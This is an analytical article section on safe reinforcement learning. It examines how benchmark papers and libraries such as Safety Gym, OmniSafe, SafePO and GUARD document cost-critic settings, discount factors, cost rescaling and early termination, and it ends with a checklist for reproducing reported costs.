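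## What papers and libraries report about these choices, and why so little

If a paper or library documents that its code ends episodes at the cost limit, readers can allow for this when they interpret the reported cost. The same is true of the cost critic, the cost discount factor $\gamma_c$ and the rescaling of costs.

The table covers benchmark papers, libraries and two recent studies. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares eight algorithms on 45 combinations of robot, task and hazard. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that starts penalizing cost before the policy reaches the cost limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) measures how the Lagrange multiplier λ affects return and cost. "In code only"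 means the documentation names a setting but its default appears only in the library's configuration files.

| Document | Critic for cost | $\gamma_c$ | $\lambda_{GAE}$ for cost | Rescaling of cost | Ending on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues (Safety Gym) | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | no, always 1,000 steps |
| Sun and colleagues (ET-MDP) | none | not used | not used | not used | at the first cost, with $r_e$ = −10 or −1 |
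| OmniSafe | separate network | in code only | in code only | in code only | only in the early-terminated algorithms |
| SafePO | separate network | 0.99, no separate value for cost | 0.95 | none in the example code | not stated |
| Zhao and colleagues (GUARD) | separate network, with one exception | 0.99, no separate value for cost | 0.95 in the text, 0.97 in the table | not stated | not stated |
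| Yang and colleagues | separate network | 0.99 | 0.95 | not stated | not stated |
| Spoor and colleagues | not stated | 0.99 | 0.95 | cost gradient scaled to match the reward gradient | not stated |

Every document that gives a discount factor reports 0.99, and $\lambda_{GAE}$ is almost always 0.95. Rescaling is the least documented choice among the methods that use a cost advantage.

### Missing values that could change a ranking

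In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues give their network sizes, batch sizes and cost limit. They write that they tuned settings by hand for each class of algorithm, but they don't report the discount factor or $\lambda_{GAE}$ they chose. This matters most for CPO. Achiam, who also co-wrote that paper, used a discount factor of 0.995 and a $\lambda_{GAE}$ of 0.5 for cost in his original CPO experiments. Readers can't tell whether the Safety Gym version of CPO kept these values.

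With Achiam's values, a prediction error ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.001 in the cost advantage. Raising $\lambda_{GAE}$ to 0.95 would make it 0.57. His search suggests that 0.95 would have done little harm but that 1 could have been harmful. Nothing in the Safety Gym paper rules out 1.

Zhao and colleagues disclose more, but some values differ between their text and their table of settings. $\lambda_{GAE}$ is 0.95 in the text and 0.97 in the table, and the value networks' learning rate is 0.01 in the text and 0.001 in the table. At γ = 0.99, an error 50 steps ahead has a weight of 4.7% with the text's $\lambda_{GAE}$ and 13% with the table's.

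Their table also lists a cost network for CPO and for the Lagrangian algorithm but none for TRPO-IPO, which adds the logarithm of the remaining cost budget to its objective. The benchmark was meant to compare safety methods under equal conditions, and IPO performed worst among the Lagrangian-type algorithms. Part of that result may come from estimating cost differently. IPO also has a problem with the cost limit of 0, because the remaining budget is then never positive and its logarithm is undefined. The code must handle that case some other way, but the paper doesn't explain how.

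The paper by Yang and colleagues does not state the units of cost, and its table of settings has no row for rescaling. Its method adds a barrier term to the objective. Below the limit, the term gives cost a weight of 1/(τ × remaining budget), where τ is 20. Near or above the limit, the weight is τ. The units make no difference below the limit, because dividing all costs by 1,000 shrinks the budget and the cost advantages alike. Above the limit, one unit of raw cost advantage has a weight of 20, but the same unit has a weight of only 0.02 if the program divides costs by 1,000 to get an average per step.

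When comparing the new method with other algorithms, Yang and colleagues capped λ at 2 for the three baselines that use a multiplier. On a running task with a cost limit of 450, two of these baselines had average costs of 519 and 515, while the new method's was 432. Yang and colleagues attribute such results to Lagrangian methods reacting slowly. But a cap of 2 can also keep a policy above the limit, and how tight the cap is depends on whether the program standardizes the advantages.

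### What a library's defaults leave open

Many papers include baselines run from a library, sometimes with a note that the settings were the defaults. In OmniSafe, those defaults depend on the algorithm and sometimes on the task. The code loads the algorithm's defaults from a file, then overwrites them with any values the file lists for the task. Two algorithms or two tasks can therefore differ in $\gamma_c$ or normalization even if a researcher changed nothing.

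OmniSafe checks the settings before training but rejects only illegal values. `cost_gamma` and `lam_c` can be anything from 0 to 1, inclusive. The check therefore accepts a $\gamma_c$ of 0, which makes the critic ignore all future cost, and a $\gamma_c$ of 1, which causes trouble at time limits.

Even a complete list of settings can mislead. OmniSafe's `standardized_cost_adv` setting only centres the cost advantages, so a paper that copied it into its table would wrongly report that they were standardized. The option to normalize the costs themselves is called `normalize_cost` in the OmniSafe documentation, `normalized_cost` in the class definition and `cost_normalize` in the code that checks it.

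However, the library makes full disclosure easy, because its configuration object has a method that writes every setting to a JSON file. Publishing that file for each run would answer most of the questions above.

SafePO's documentation contains a brief sensitivity study, the only one among these libraries. The developers found that normalizing observations, rewards and costs each had a visible effect on performance. Normalizing observations consistently improved results, but normalizing rewards didn't always help, particularly on the Hopper and Walker running tasks. The developers don't say whether normalizing costs helped or hurt, or by how much, and the example code that follows normalizes only observations.

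### Why the documents leave so much out

None of these authors gives a reason for an omission, so every explanation is an inference from what the documents do contain.

The theory may partly explain why papers report so little about these choices. Zhao and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Spoor and colleagues all define the expected return and the expected cost as discounted sums with the same γ. With one γ in the equations, a single row for the discount factor looks complete, and GUARD's table has only one. But the other two papers list a separate $\gamma_c$, although Yang's table describes $\gamma_C$ as "discount for reward", probably by mistake. The theory better explains why a settings table might omit standardization and early termination. Neither is part of the definition of a CMDP, so an author who checks the table against the equations wouldn't notice that they are missing.

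The reuse of code and settings is better documented. Ray and colleagues built their version of PPO on Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library for reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues built GUARD on Safety Gym and Spinning Up, among others. SafePO's developers describe their PPO and TRPO settings as "basically the same as community version". Sun and colleagues took their settings from the paper that introduced TD3. GUARD's reuse of Spinning Up may explain why its text contradicts its table. Spinning Up's TRPO code defaults to a $\lambda_{GAE}$ of 0.97 and a value network learning rate of 0.001, which match GUARD's table. The table may therefore show the settings the program used, while the text describes something else.

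Inheritance explains why the values are so uniform and probably explains some of the lack of reporting, since people rarely report a choice they didn't make. The agreement on 0.99 and 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that these values suit costs, because Spinning Up has no cost signal and its defaults weren't meant for one.

Baselines receive less attention than new methods. For the CPO and PPO-Lagrangian baselines in their maze experiments, Sun and colleagues give batch sizes but no discount factor, $\lambda_{GAE}$ or normalization. Yang and colleagues report more, with a column of settings for each baseline, but they tuned one coefficient of their own method for each scenario and list a single set of values per baseline for all robots.

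In ablations too, authors test the parts they invented, which is what reviewers ask for. Sun and colleagues varied how much history their context model reads, the size and type of its network, whether the policy and the critic share it, and the termination reward $r_e$. Yang and colleagues varied τ and the weight of their added exploration reward. The cost critic and its discount factor are not part of any paper's contribution, so authors have little reason to test them.

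Page limits explain little of this underreporting, because the settings are usually in an appendix, where there is plenty of room. GUARD's appendix lists the sensors and motors of its robots one by one, and easily had room for a line on normalization. The Safety Gym paper is a preprint with 21 pages before its references. Sun and colleagues have an appendix called "Reproduction Checklist", which covers the networks, $r_e$, the batch sizes and the hardware.

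Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Ray and colleagues call training on all eighteen Safety Gym environments "computationally taxing". With three seeds, one algorithm needs 2.16 billion simulated steps, five sixths of them for the four-legged Doggo robot. When computing time is limited, they recommend using six environments, which cuts the total by almost 80%. In GUARD, a run took about 7 hours for simple robots and 60 hours for complex ones. If only the two robots that trained for longer count as complex, the eight algorithms with two seeds each needed roughly 13,500 hours of training. Most groups could not repeat that for every alternative setting, but a study limited to one algorithm would need much less computing time.

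### Isolating one component: the Lagrange multiplier

In a study of this kind, first published in October 2025, Spoor and colleagues varied only λ in PPO-Lagrangian and held the networks, the discount factors and $\lambda_{GAE}$ constant. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a point robot navigates among hazards or inside a boundary, and in the other four, a simulated robot runs under a speed limit.

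For each task, they trained agents with λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds per value and 35 million steps per run. Averaging return and cost over the last 5% of training gave one point per value, and the points form a curve showing the return achievable at each level of cost. They then compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task: a fixed λ chosen from these curves, the usual gradient update, and a controller of the type that Stooke and colleagues introduced. In total they trained 2,480 agents.

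The table shows some of the results, with return followed by cost.

| Task and cost limit | Fixed λ | Gradient update | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| PointCircle1, 25 | 45.16 / 4.75 | 41.80 / 19.94 | 46.10 / 23.37 |
| Hopper velocity, 25 | 1,292 / 6.31 | 1,683 / 24.54 | 1,444 / 26.56 |
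| Hopper velocity, 400 | 1,980 / 428.91 | 1,683 / 357.75 | 1,713 / 347.49 |

No method was best on every task, and the best one often changed with the cost limit. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit, two by only about 0.5. The λ needed to meet a given limit also varied from task to task, so a value that works on one task can't be relied on for another.

The slope of these curves also determines how much a program's settings matter. On PointGoal1, the gradient update got more than three times as much return at a limit of 25 as at a limit of 10, or about one extra unit of return per unit of cost. If a different $\gamma_c$ or normalization let the policy settle 5 units of cost higher, its return would rise by about 5. On the Hopper task, the same update got a return of 1,683 at both limits, even though its cost rose from about 25 to 358. An ablation on one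 or two tasks could therefore make a setting look important or irrelevant, depending on the tasks chosen. Spoor and colleagues recommend evaluating algorithms at several limits per task, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1.

The fixed-λ and controller columns need some caution. The fixed λ was chosen from smoothed curves, and the smoothing sometimes put it far off target. On PointCircle1 the chosen λ gave a cost of 4.75 against a limit of 25, so the fixed-λ column isn't a true optimum. The controller was tested with only one set of gains, as the paper acknowledges. By the paper's formula, an excess cost of 17 per episode adds only about 0.0017 to λ per epoch, so raising λ by 1 would take about 570 of the run's 1,750 epochs. The controller's cost of 27.47 at a limit of 10 may therefore reflect these gains more than controllers in general.

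Spoor and colleagues don't report whether they standardized the cost advantages, but this matters less in their program than in most because they used the gradient scaling from Stooke and colleagues, which cancels any change in the overall size of the cost advantages. As a result, their λ values carry over only to programs with the same scaling.

The study's compute figures can also be used to estimate what an ablation would require. Each run took about 23 core-hours, and the whole project took about 57,000. Testing one alternative for each of the four choices (the cost critic, $\gamma_c$, rescaling and termination) against a common baseline on the same tasks, with ten seeds, would take 400 runs. That is about 9,200 core-hours, or 24 days on a 16-core machine. Testing all sixteen combinations would take 1,280 runs, about half the size of Spoor's study.

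On some tasks, the final cost varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 8. Detecting a difference of 5 between two settings at two standard errors then takes about 20 seeds per setting, which doubles the smaller ablation to around 18,400 core-hours. GUARD's two seeds and Safety Gym's three are too few. The compute required may explain why papers that introduce a new method omit such tests, but not why no one has published them separately, since Spoor and colleagues used three times as much compute on λ alone.

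### What a reader needs to reproduce a reported cost

Most of the following fits in a table of about fifteen rows:

- The network that predicts cost: separate, shared with the reward critic, combined with it, or none.
- The discount factor and $\lambda_{GAE}$, each given separately for reward and cost.
- Any rescaling of observations, rewards, costs and advantages. For advantages, this includes whether the program divides by the standard deviation or only subtracts the mean, whether it uses the whole batch or each minibatch, and whether it does this before or after mixing reward with cost.
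- The starting value, learning rate, optimizer and upper bound of λ, and whether the program divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ.
- The cost limit, and whether the program compares it with a discounted or an undiscounted cost.
- The maximum episode length and the rule for ending an episode early, with the value of $r_e$ and what the critics predict after the last step.
- Whether the evaluation used the same stopping rule as training, and the average episode length.
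- The number of seeds and training steps, and the part of training over which the authors averaged the results.
- The version of the library and the exported configuration file for every algorithm and task, including the baselines.
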